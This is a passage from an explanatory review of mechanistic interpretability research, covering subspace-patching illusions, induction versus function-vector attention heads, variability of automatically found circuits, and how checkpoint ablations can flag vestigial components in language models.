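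Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that removing the unread part of a direction can also lead us to reject a direction that the network uses. In the toy network, raising the working unit by 2 and lowering the silent unit by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the working unit's direction has an unread part. When they removed that part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8.

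This figure depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to length 1. Subspace patching normally requires this, but Wu and colleagues don't do it. Without rescaling, the same test on the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the misleading direction does better than the working one. With rescaling, both give 5. Either way, the test can't identify the working direction in this toy network, which supports their doubts about the test.

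Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on real models. Patching the neuron block's direction made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the score by nearly half still matters. Wu and colleagues criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, for training and testing a direction on the same pair of facts. They say that well-supported cases would reveal latent causal structure, not an illusion.

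The comparison with the whole block doesn't rely on the disputed test. Replacing everything in the block didn't move the answer towards the wrong name, so the trained direction produced an effect that the whole block doesn't. The block could still contain two real signals that cancel. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* considers this unlikely, since similar cancelling signals would probably have to exist in every neuron block between two communicating components.

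Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if one direction in the block accounts for 46.7% and the whole block for −8%, the rest of the block must contribute about −55 percentage points.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this kind of excess to the usual training loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the direction's effect exceeds that of replacing the whole state. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing that entire state did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. Deeper inside the network,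 trained directions also changed the answer at places where replacing the whole state had no significant effect, largely by altering attention.

Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim to settle whether such effects are illusions or latent structure, but their comparison shows how much of an effect the network itself produces at a given place. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by patching the residual stream and by choosing directions that are as independent of one another as possible, rather than those with the largest effects.

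### When a leftover seems to revive

A head may have no effect in the intact network but matter after a researcher ablates the main heads. It could be a leftover that has come back into use, or it could be reacting to an ablation value that the main heads never produce. Repeating the experiment with mean, resample and optimal ablation would help distinguish these explanations. If the head matters only when the researcher sets the main heads' outputs to zero, the zero value is the most likely cause.

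Researchers could then weaken the main signal by degrees to see how the head responds. If the head opposes the answer at full signal, it is active in the intact network and so isn't vestigial. If it contributes nothing at full signal but more as the signal weakens, it may still be useful on ordinary inputs where the main signal is weak. Researchers could look for such inputs and ablate only the head on them to see whether the output changes, which would show that the intact network still uses the head.

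A revival under subspace patching is much weaker evidence, because researchers can produce one even in a neuron block with random weights. The revival shows that activity in the component could change the answer, which may be equally true of a vestigial component, a backup, or a component that never did anything useful.

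## How do partly replaced mechanisms distort a circuit?

A component can matter to a network for a different reason than its appearance suggests. Suppose an attention head copied repeated words early in training and later took on another job, but kept some of its copying pattern. Ablating the head in the finished network hurts performance, and a researcher who sees the pattern will probably conclude that the network needed the copying. The ablation measures the damage correctly, but the damage comes from losing the head's later job. The best-studied case comes from language models, where researchers have disagreed about which heads let a model pick up a task from its prompt.

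### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model can answer "Cairo" without any change to its weights. This is called few-shot in-context learning. Researchers first credited it to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Later, researchers pointed to function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task (here, naming the capital) called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model do the task without any examples in the prompt.

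Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. One, the induction score, is essentially the attention measure that Sabry and Belz used, averaged here over 1,000 sequences of 50 random tokens, each written twice.

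If "blue" follows "cat" in the first copy, a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on "blue" at the second "cat" scores 0.8 at that position.

For the function-vector score, they recorded a head's average output over normal prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average:

function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

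If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 12% (invented figures), the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. The final score is an average over many tasks.

In each model, Yin and Steinhardt labelled the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. In most models, though, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function-vector head would therefore rank roughly 50th to 100th on induction, just outside the induction group of about 20 heads. Its induction pattern may still be weak in absolute terms, because most heads score low on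 both measures.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, replacing their outputs with averages, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they hadn't used to score the heads. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing the top function-vector heads reduced it most. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads converged, but the two sets also overlapped more.

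To separate the two groups, they repeated the experiment with one change. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function-vector score and took the next one in the ranking. They did the reverse when ablating function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

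Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and ablating its 20 strongest induction heads reduces this to 58%. Three of the 20 are also function-vector heads. If the researcher keeps those three and ablates the next three strongest induction heads instead, accuracy is 68%, the same as after ablating 20 random heads. Ten of the 12 points lost in the first experiment therefore depended on the three heads with both properties, so the 12-point drop doesn't measure the contribution of copying alone.

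Excluding those three heads doesn't show which of their properties matters. Yin and Steinhardt infer that it is the function vector, because ablating function-vector heads outside the top induction group also does serious damage. This is plausible, but their rule leaves out only the top 2% of induction heads, so many of the function-vector heads they ablate probably still have more of an induction pattern than most heads do.

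The comparison also favours function-vector heads because their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot answers, while the induction score is based on attention alone. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. A more even comparison would choose induction heads by their effect on copying. The intact function-vector heads might also compensate for the ablated induction heads. Ablating both groups together could help reveal this.

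The result still casts doubt on earlier attributions. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance fell by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, and the models lost most of the benefit of examples on ordinary language tasks. Some of this damage may have come from heads with both properties. But they also disabled the induction attention pattern itself, a more specific test than removing a whole head. Abstract patterns may also require something like copying, so their attribution is more doubtful for the language tasks. Sabry and Belz also chose induction heads by attention pattern alone, so copying may not account for all the accuracy their models lost after ablation.

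### Why induction heads are not simply leftovers

Early studies of induction heads often measured in-context learning in another way, by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the beginning:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

If a model's losses at these positions are 3.2 and 2.7, the difference is 0.5. With exclusion, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. So an induction head that looks dispensable for few-shot tasks may still help predict ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusions differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure.

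Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, help explain why the measures diverge. In their training text, 31.7% of tokens completed a token pair that had appeared earlier in the same context, so copying could predict them. The token-loss difference normally jumps when induction heads form, but the jump disappeared when the researchers calculated the difference only from tokens that copying couldn't predict. The token-loss difference therefore mostly tracks copying, which induction heads would be expected to help with.

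How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how its developers built it. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with two alternatives. One grew from 4 layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers during training. The other passed its input through the same block of layers more than once. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores harmed few-shot performance and late-token prediction more in the two alternatives than in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads remained important, but researchers can't assume that induction heads are dispensable for few-shot tasks in these models.

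### Did induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had early induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

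They don't say how many heads changed, and the order in which the heads formed may explain much of the asymmetry. Most induction heads had formed thousands of steps before any strong function-vector heads appeared, so few of them could have started out as function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture two explanations. They favour the one in which induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and training gradually replaces the simpler mechanism with the better one. The induction pattern that remains would be partly left over from the earlier mechanism. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

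The other explanation is that the heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention patterns have to serve more purposes. The remaining induction pattern would then be a working second function. Falling scores fit both explanations, but Yin and Steinhardt think this one fits poorly with the damage from ablating function-vector heads that have low induction scores. The 2% cut-off weakens that argument.

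Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads became strong, so induction heads may have supported the ability at first. However, the experiments ablated heads only in the finished models, and ablating them at early checkpoints would test this more directly.

### Evidence against a necessary stepping stone

Şahin and colleagues tested whether few-shot learning needs the usual rapid formation of induction heads. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but one received no training signal from tokens that copying could predict. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 80%. In the altered model, only one did, and accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. The researchers also trained a control model, withholding the signal from an equal number of randomly chosen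 tokens. At step 5,000, the control model repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the altered one.

Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model, and they mattered more for few-shot tasks than heads with strong induction patterns. On 34 tasks that require more than copying from the prompt, the altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers excluded prompt examples that shared the right answer, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

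A model can develop function-vector heads with far less induction than usual. But some induction remained, and a small amount might be enough for function-vector heads to develop from it. The result also doesn't show how these heads form in ordinary training, where many could still begin as induction heads even if they don't have to.

A head may also show an induction pattern without having copied tokens earlier in training. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer contained a head that attends to the previous token, and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest induction score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five induction heads at the end of training. The effect is small, but it suggests that some heads are biased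 towards the induction pattern before training. The pattern also doesn't guarantee copying. In the altered model, six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

The two functions may not even be separate. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites earlier work in which function-vector heads largely overlapped with symbolic induction heads (correlation 0.82), which continue abstract patterns whatever the items are. The paper tested the connection in Gemma 2 2B, using one rule in which the third item repeats the first (ABA) and one in which it repeats the second (ABB).

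Without examples in the prompt, the model was right 1% of the time on ABA and 11% on ABB. Adding a function vector raised accuracy to 86% and 89%. With seven symbolic induction heads ablated, the vector still gave 65% on ABA and 89% on ABB, so it could replace those heads completely on ABB and partly on ABA. If function-vector heads perform a more abstract kind of induction, training may have extended the old function instead of replacing it, and the remaining pattern wouldn't be vestigial.

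### Similar damage from different functions

Even when two groups of heads do different jobs, ablating either can lower accuracy by much the same amount. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that translating a list of words needs both function-vector heads and concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning instead of its exact tokens. Ablating either group lowers translation accuracy. To tell the groups apart, the researchers transferred the heads' outputs from one translation prompt to another. Transferring the function-vector heads' outputs changed the language of the answer for some language pairs, while transferring the concept heads' outputs changed which word the model translated. The kind of mistake the model makes can therefore be better evidence of a head's function than the number of mistakes.

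Researchers can also make the opposite error and drop a head from a circuit because its old pattern has gone. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows heads through the training of three language models with about a billion parameters. In one of them, OLMoE, a head's induction score fell from 156 to 1 times a reference level, while its score for detecting repeated tokens rose to 226 times. Ablating the head at the final checkpoint still lowered accuracy on an induction task by 3.1 percentage points. Detecting repeated tokens is part of how the model performs induction, so the head had stayed in the circuit but changed its role, and a search based on the induction pattern alone would have missed it.

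### How a circuit acquires surplus parts

Researchers often find circuits automatically. One widely used method, ACDC, starts with every connection between components and ablates the connections one at a time, using values from another input. It removes a connection from the circuit if ablating it barely changes the network's output probabilities, and keeps it otherwise.

A partial residue can pass ACDC's test because it still has some effect. It may pass even if that effect is slightly harmful, because ACDC, like optimal ablation, compares the output with the intact network's predictions.

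When connections are redundant, the circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose a new connection and an old one can each produce the answer alone. If ACDC tests the new one first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. The old connection is then necessary and stays. Testing them in the opposite order would leave only the new connection. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour, but neither shows which connection contributed more in the intact network.

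In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how much circuits can vary when the task stays the same. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must answer D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh words each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

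The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number of connections in either. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, as they would if the model handled rare and common words differently. To test whether it did, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others.

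| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Connections that seemed specialised for one condition helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped that one. Adding the same number of random connections gained only 1 to 3 points. The circuits look specialised but don't behave that way, a mismatch that Bayat Makou and colleagues call phantom specialisation.

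These connections were replaceable, but adding them to the core raised accuracy considerably. They achieved nothing on their own, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three runs for their condition. In models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99% of the difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. Researchers who run ACDC only once can't tell which connections belong to this stable group.

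Whole circuits were less interchangeable than the added connections. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the condition-specific connections again helped other conditions nearly as much as their own (94% to 99%), but the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger.

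To check that their method could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on the first token, a model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them, but it could still miss specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features within a component.

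The way researchers test a circuit can hide its gaps. Many studies keep all the outputs of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the shared core this way, its accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. This is a particular problem for a head with two functions, because including the head for one function also preserves whatever the other contributes.

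Bayat Makou and colleagues studied only finished models and don't trace any of the surplus connections to earlier training. They describe the condition-specific connections as by-products of the search and leave the analysis of Pythia's checkpoints to future work. The connections could be leftovers, backups or alternative routes that developed together.

Researchers know where the similar parts in Kapl and colleagues' grown model came from. Most of its strong induction heads descended from heads that already had the pattern early in growth, and duplicating layers spread the pattern through the network. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores did more damage in this model than in the ordinary one, so their shared origin is no evidence that they are idle.

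## Why can the finished network not show that a part is left over?

Even a complete set of ablations of the finished network can't show whether a component was useful earlier in training. A small invented network illustrates why.

### Four components and sixteen combinations

The network's output is a margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Component P, the primary path, adds 3 to the margin. Component B, the backup, adds max(0, 2.5 − P's contribution), which is 0 while P works and 2.5 once P is removed. Components V and N have equally large weights, but both write to a part of the residual stream that no later component reads.

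| Component removed | Margin before | Margin after | Ablation effect (fall in margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B, with P already gone | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| V, in any combination | 3.0, 2.5 or 0 | unchanged | 0 |
| N, in any combination | 3.0, 2.5 or 0 | unchanged | 0 |

Each of the four components can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. The margin is 3 in the eight that include P, 2.5 in the four that have B but not P, and 0 in the four that have neither. Removing only P lowers the margin by 0.5, so P looks minor. Removing only B, V or N leaves the margin at 3, so those three look identical. The proof about dormant backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* covers cases like B. Once P is gone, removing B lowers the margin to 0 and removing V or N still has no effect. This distinguishes B from the other two, but no ablation distinguishes V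 from N.

Suppose the developers saved a checkpoint at step 1,000. Removing V from that checkpoint lowers the margin by 1.2, while removing N changes nothing at that or any other checkpoint. V is therefore vestigial, and N never did anything useful.

Other methods of studying the finished network have the same limit. If two training runs ended with exactly the same weights, but V had been useful at step 1,000 in only one of them, V would be vestigial only in that run. Every measurement of the finished networks, including a reading of every weight, would still give the same result for both.

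Real training runs are unlikely to produce exactly the same network, and a finished network may retain traces of its training history that ablation doesn't detect. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of image classifiers that had different training histories followed by the same final training data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations still differed according to their histories, even after 50,000 further updates on common data. This makes it more plausible that researchers could sometimes infer a network's history from its final state. But finding a difference between two networks with known histories is easier than reconstructing the history of one, and the result doesn't identify any leftover component. If V's weights still formed an orderly copying pattern, researchers would have reason to suspect, but not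 proof, that V once copied something.

### Does the past matter if a component does nothing now?

If V has no effect in any combination, it does not help explain the network's present behaviour, so one could argue that its past is irrelevant. Some definitions of mechanistic interpretability support this view. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, defines the field partly by its aim of explaining a network's output probabilities from the network alone. V's usefulness at step 1,000 has no obvious place in such an explanation.

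Much of this objection is right. Someone who has established that V is inert can leave it out of a circuit, or delete it to save computation, without asking whether it was ever useful. V and N are equivalent for both purposes. V's earlier effect of 1.2 also doesn't give it a function today, because V had that effect in a network with different weights.

Philosophers of biology make a similar distinction between what a part contributes now and why it is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, argues that explaining each is a separate project with its own legitimate sense of "function". Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, gives the example of a bit of dirt that happens to act as a one-way valve in a pipe. The dirt controls the flow, but that isn't why it is there. Similarly, B's contribution of 2.5 after P fails doesn't show that training shaped it as a backup.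 The second sense of function usually applies to things that reproduce, but Garson extends it to things that only persist, such as neurons that outlast others because of what they do. Weights fit this version better, although *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that training adjusts weights towards lower loss, whereas mutations are random.

Griffiths also defines a vestige in a way that helps with partly replaced mechanisms. A trait is a vestige relative to a past function if it stopped serving that function so long ago that a useless trait would normally have shrunk by now. It is a vestige outright if this holds for all its past functions. Baring the teeth, for instance, began in some primates as preparation for attack and in humans only expresses anger, so it is a vestige relative to attack but still useful. An attention head that has changed functions is likewise a vestige relative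 to its old function but still useful. The definition also includes vestiges that haven't shrunk, such as V, whose weights are large.

### What history adds to a zero effect

The objection assumes that the researcher knows V is inert, which is realistic only in a tiny network. A network with n components has 2ⁿ combinations to test, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Testing all 487,344 groups of three heads would cover almost none of these combinations, and each one could behave differently on different inputs. A finding of zero effect in a real network is therefore always provisional.

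Training history can help a researcher choose which combinations to test first. If V did P's current job at step 1,000, an obvious test is to remove P and then V. Nothing in N's history suggests a particular test. But V's history doesn't predict the result, because a component that used to do P's job could now be a backup or inert.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), the study of ambiguous words that Trott worked on, makes this kind of comparison. It ablated two heads in the same layer of the small language model Pythia-14M, separately and together, at many checkpoints. At step 2,000, ablating both did much more damage to that layer's representations than ablating either one alone. By the last checkpoints, ablating only the second head did nearly as much damage as ablating both. The first head was therefore useful earlier but added little by the end, even with the second head gone. That makes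 the first head a promising candidate for a leftover, though the evidence covers only one task and one layer's representations.

Training history can also explain structure that would otherwise look functional. In the same study's experiments on the larger Pythia-410M, ablating the heads that link ambiguous words to their context impaired the model during training, but by the end it had no more effect than ablating baseline heads. A researcher with only the final model might keep searching for a task on which the heads matter, or assume that self-repair was hiding their contribution. The earlier checkpoints suggest that the heads specialised when the model depended on them and later became less important. But they don't rule out the possibility that self-repair grew during training and hid a contribution the heads still make.

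A circuit can also lose many of its components during training. On the task where two attention heads lost their early roles, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* counted the components needed to recover 80% of the measured result. The search needed 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at the end of training, so at least 11 of the original 24 were not in the final set. Someone who searched only the final model couldn't tell the missing components from ones that had never belonged to the circuit. Some of them may still contribute, because the search stopped at 80% and could pass over a component that duplicated another.

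Establishing this kind of history requires more than one early checkpoint. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a period in language-model training when a model does worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. The model already copies the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, but the computation that later suppresses it is still weak. The paper also reports computations in several models that were harmful early in training and useful later. A zero or negative effect at step 1,000 would therefore not have shown that N was useless throughout training.

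### Could further training bring a leftover back into use?

Developers usually train a language model further after its initial training, for example to make it follow instructions. If this further training can revive an old mechanism, the difference between V and N could affect the model's later behavior even if it has no effect now. There is some evidence that such revival is possible, but it mostly concerns abilities rather than individual components.

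*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar with rules at several levels, then fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted. The network soon stopped producing the deleted rules. When the researchers retrained it on the original grammar, it relearned the rules at levels 2 to 4 much faster than a network starting from random weights. This advantage shrank with longer fine-tuning and eventually disappeared. At level 1, the fine-tuned network was slower than the fresh one no matter how long the fine-tuning had lasted, because it first had to undo the suppression.

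An unused ability can therefore leave something behind that speeds up relearning, but only for a limited time and not for every rule. The relearning times don't show which components were responsible. The fine-tuning also suppressed rules that had been working, which differs from replacing an old mechanism with a better one during training.

Studies of language models point in a similar direction. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several in which further training largely reused or strengthened existing mechanisms, and one in which it bypassed an ability but left it in place. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that some backup name-movers in GPT-2 small became name-movers during fine-tuning on the Mary and John task. This is direct evidence that training can turn a backup into a main component, but nobody has shown that those backups were leftovers. The idle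 neurons that helped Sager and colleagues' small networks switch from addition to subtraction are closer to the case of V, although nobody has shown that they were useful earlier either.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to activate many idle heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that it barely changed the distribution of heads' inactivity scores. This suggests only that the net change was small, since some heads could have become active while others became idle.

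V would be hard to revive, because a later layer would first have to develop weights that use its output. Training could recruit N in the same way if N's output were useful. V's output is probably more likely to be useful than N's because it was useful before, at least if the new task resembles the old one. But no published experiment appears to have first established that a component was vestigial and then shown that further training brought it back into use. The possibility of reuse is a reason to be careful about deleting or ignoring leftovers, but there is not yet good reason to expect it.

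### Components that matter on rare inputs

A component can also look vestigial because it matters on only a few inputs. Suppose component R has an ablation effect of 2 on one input in 1,000 and no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.002, so a researcher who ignored everything below 0.01 would discard R, even though its effect on the inputs where R matters is four times that of P in the invented network.

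Even a researcher who looked at individual inputs could easily miss the ones on which R matters. A random sample of 100 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance. A larger sample may not help if all the test inputs come from one source, as with the head in Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text.

The same study, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, built a small transformer in which it is easier to see what each part does. Most of the time, the model had to predict the next character from the current one. After a "t", an "e" or a space, it had to repeat the character before that one instead. Setting the attention head's output to zero ruined the copying but left the ordinary predictions unaffected. The head's function was easy to find because these three characters are common, but on text without them the head would have seemed useless.

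An image classifier's overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) looks for pictures on which pruned networks (those missing many of their weights) tend to disagree with unpruned ones. The pruned networks were also more sensitive to corrupted pictures, which ordinary test accuracy can miss. Someone testing a suspected leftover could similarly examine the inputs whose outputs change most after the ablation.

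Checking R's history might make the mistake more convincing. Suppose R had an effect of 1.2 on every input at step 1,000, and other components then took over the common cases, leaving R with the rare ones. R's average effect would fall from 1.2 to 0.002, almost exactly like V's decline from 1.2 to zero, but the network would still depend on R for one input in 1,000.

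## How are checkpoints used to flag leftover parts?

Researchers can look for leftovers by ablating the same component at different saved checkpoints. Typically, ablating a leftover hurts performance at some point in training but not later, even though the component still shows some visible sign of its old function.

### The procedure

To search for such components, a researcher would:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as copying repeated text, and a structural signature that goes with it, such as how much attention a head puts on the token it should copy.
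2. Choose an ablation effect, and keep the replacement value, test inputs and output measure the same at every checkpoint.
3. At each checkpoint, measure the component's signature in the intact network, then ablate the component and record the effect.
4. Flag the component if its effect rose clearly above the noise and later fell to almost nothing while its signature stayed.

The table shows invented results for three attention heads. "Attention" is the share of the head's attention on the token to be copied, and "effect" is the rise in loss when the head is ablated.

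| Training step | In use: attention | In use: effect | Leftover: attention | Leftover: effect | Never used: attention | Never used: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| 143,000 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

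At step 143,000, the leftover and the head that was never used look the same, like V and N in the invented four-component network.

The researcher has to choose thresholds to make the rule exact. For example, it could require a peak effect of at least 0.05, a final effect below a tenth of that peak, and a final signature at least 80% of its own peak. The leftover passes because its effect fell from 0.40 to 0.01 while its attention fell only from 0.78 to 0.70. Without the minimum peak effect, the head that was never used would also pass, because its effect fell from 0.01 to 0.

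This rule combines practices from several studies. None of the studies discussed here measured its error rates by applying it to components with a known history and counting false alarms and misses. The work on class-selective neurons in image classifiers comes close to using both halves of the rule, but it followed groups of neurons instead of single ones. The rest of the evidence comes from language models and one toy transformer.

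### Effects that last and effects that fade

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) ran an early large set of ablations across training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied 34 transformers and performed more than 50,000 head ablations. For their small models, which had one to six layers, they saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps. They removed heads one at a time and recorded the change in how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

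In the small models without neuron blocks, induction heads accounted for almost all of this improvement from the time they formed until the end of training, like the "in use" head in the table. But these runs covered only about 10 billion tokens, which may be too few for a head to fall out of use. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found a head that began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion.

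Olsson and colleagues also found a head that a search by signature would have missed. It developed in the second half of training in a six-layer model and was not an induction head, but ablating it changed the model's predictions in much the same way as reverting the model to a point before induction heads formed. They had no explanation for it.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, report an effect that did fade. They trained an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. Each prompt showed two labelled handwritten characters, then repeated one of them, and the network had to give its label. Labels were random in every prompt, so the network couldn't memorise them. For a while, it guessed between the two labels in the prompt and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy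 rose to 99.99%.

To measure the first-layer heads' direct effect on the answer, Singh and colleagues ran the network intact and stored the second layer's attention patterns and the vectors it copied from. They then set the first-layer heads' outputs to zero and ran the network again using the stored patterns and vectors, so the second layer worked as before.

Removing the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output lowered the finished network's accuracy by only 0.01 points. At checkpoints from before the induction heads formed, the same ablation raised the loss. So the first-layer heads had contributed directly to the answer early in training and then stopped.

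The heads were still essential. Three of them supply the previous-token information that the induction heads use. When Singh and colleagues removed those three and let the second layer's attention patterns change in response, accuracy dropped to about 70%. The vestigial part was one route out of the first layer, and a researcher who ablated whole heads would have seen only a large effect. They describe the early contribution for the first layer as a whole, so it isn't clear whether it came from the same heads that later fed the induction heads.

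Part of the fade could come from measuring loss in a network that has become nearly perfect. With two possible answers, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. Suppose a head adds 1 to the margin. When the total margin is 1, removing the head raises the loss by 0.38, from 0.31 to 0.69. When the total margin is 10, removing it raises the loss by less than 0.0001. Tracking the margin as well as the loss would show that the head's contribution hasn't changed.

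### Heads that the rule would miss

Some of the best candidates for vestigial heads in language models would fail the rule because they also lost their signature. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* looked for induction heads separately at each checkpoint. In each of its three models, of the heads that showed a strong induction pattern either when such heads first appeared or at the end, only about a third showed it at both points.

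In Pythia-1B, three early induction heads lost the induction pattern and became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. When these heads had just formed, ablating all three lowered accuracy on an induction task by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, ablating them raised accuracy by 0.3 points, about the same as ablating random heads from the same layers. Ablating a head in OLMoE that had become an attention sink had similarly little effect.

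The two figures for Pythia-1B aren't directly comparable, because accuracy on this task was only 4% to 5% at the final checkpoint and could not have dropped by 10 points again. Comparing heads within that checkpoint is safer. Ablating the heads that still had the induction pattern lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, so the former induction heads were idle while the current ones still contributed to the task.

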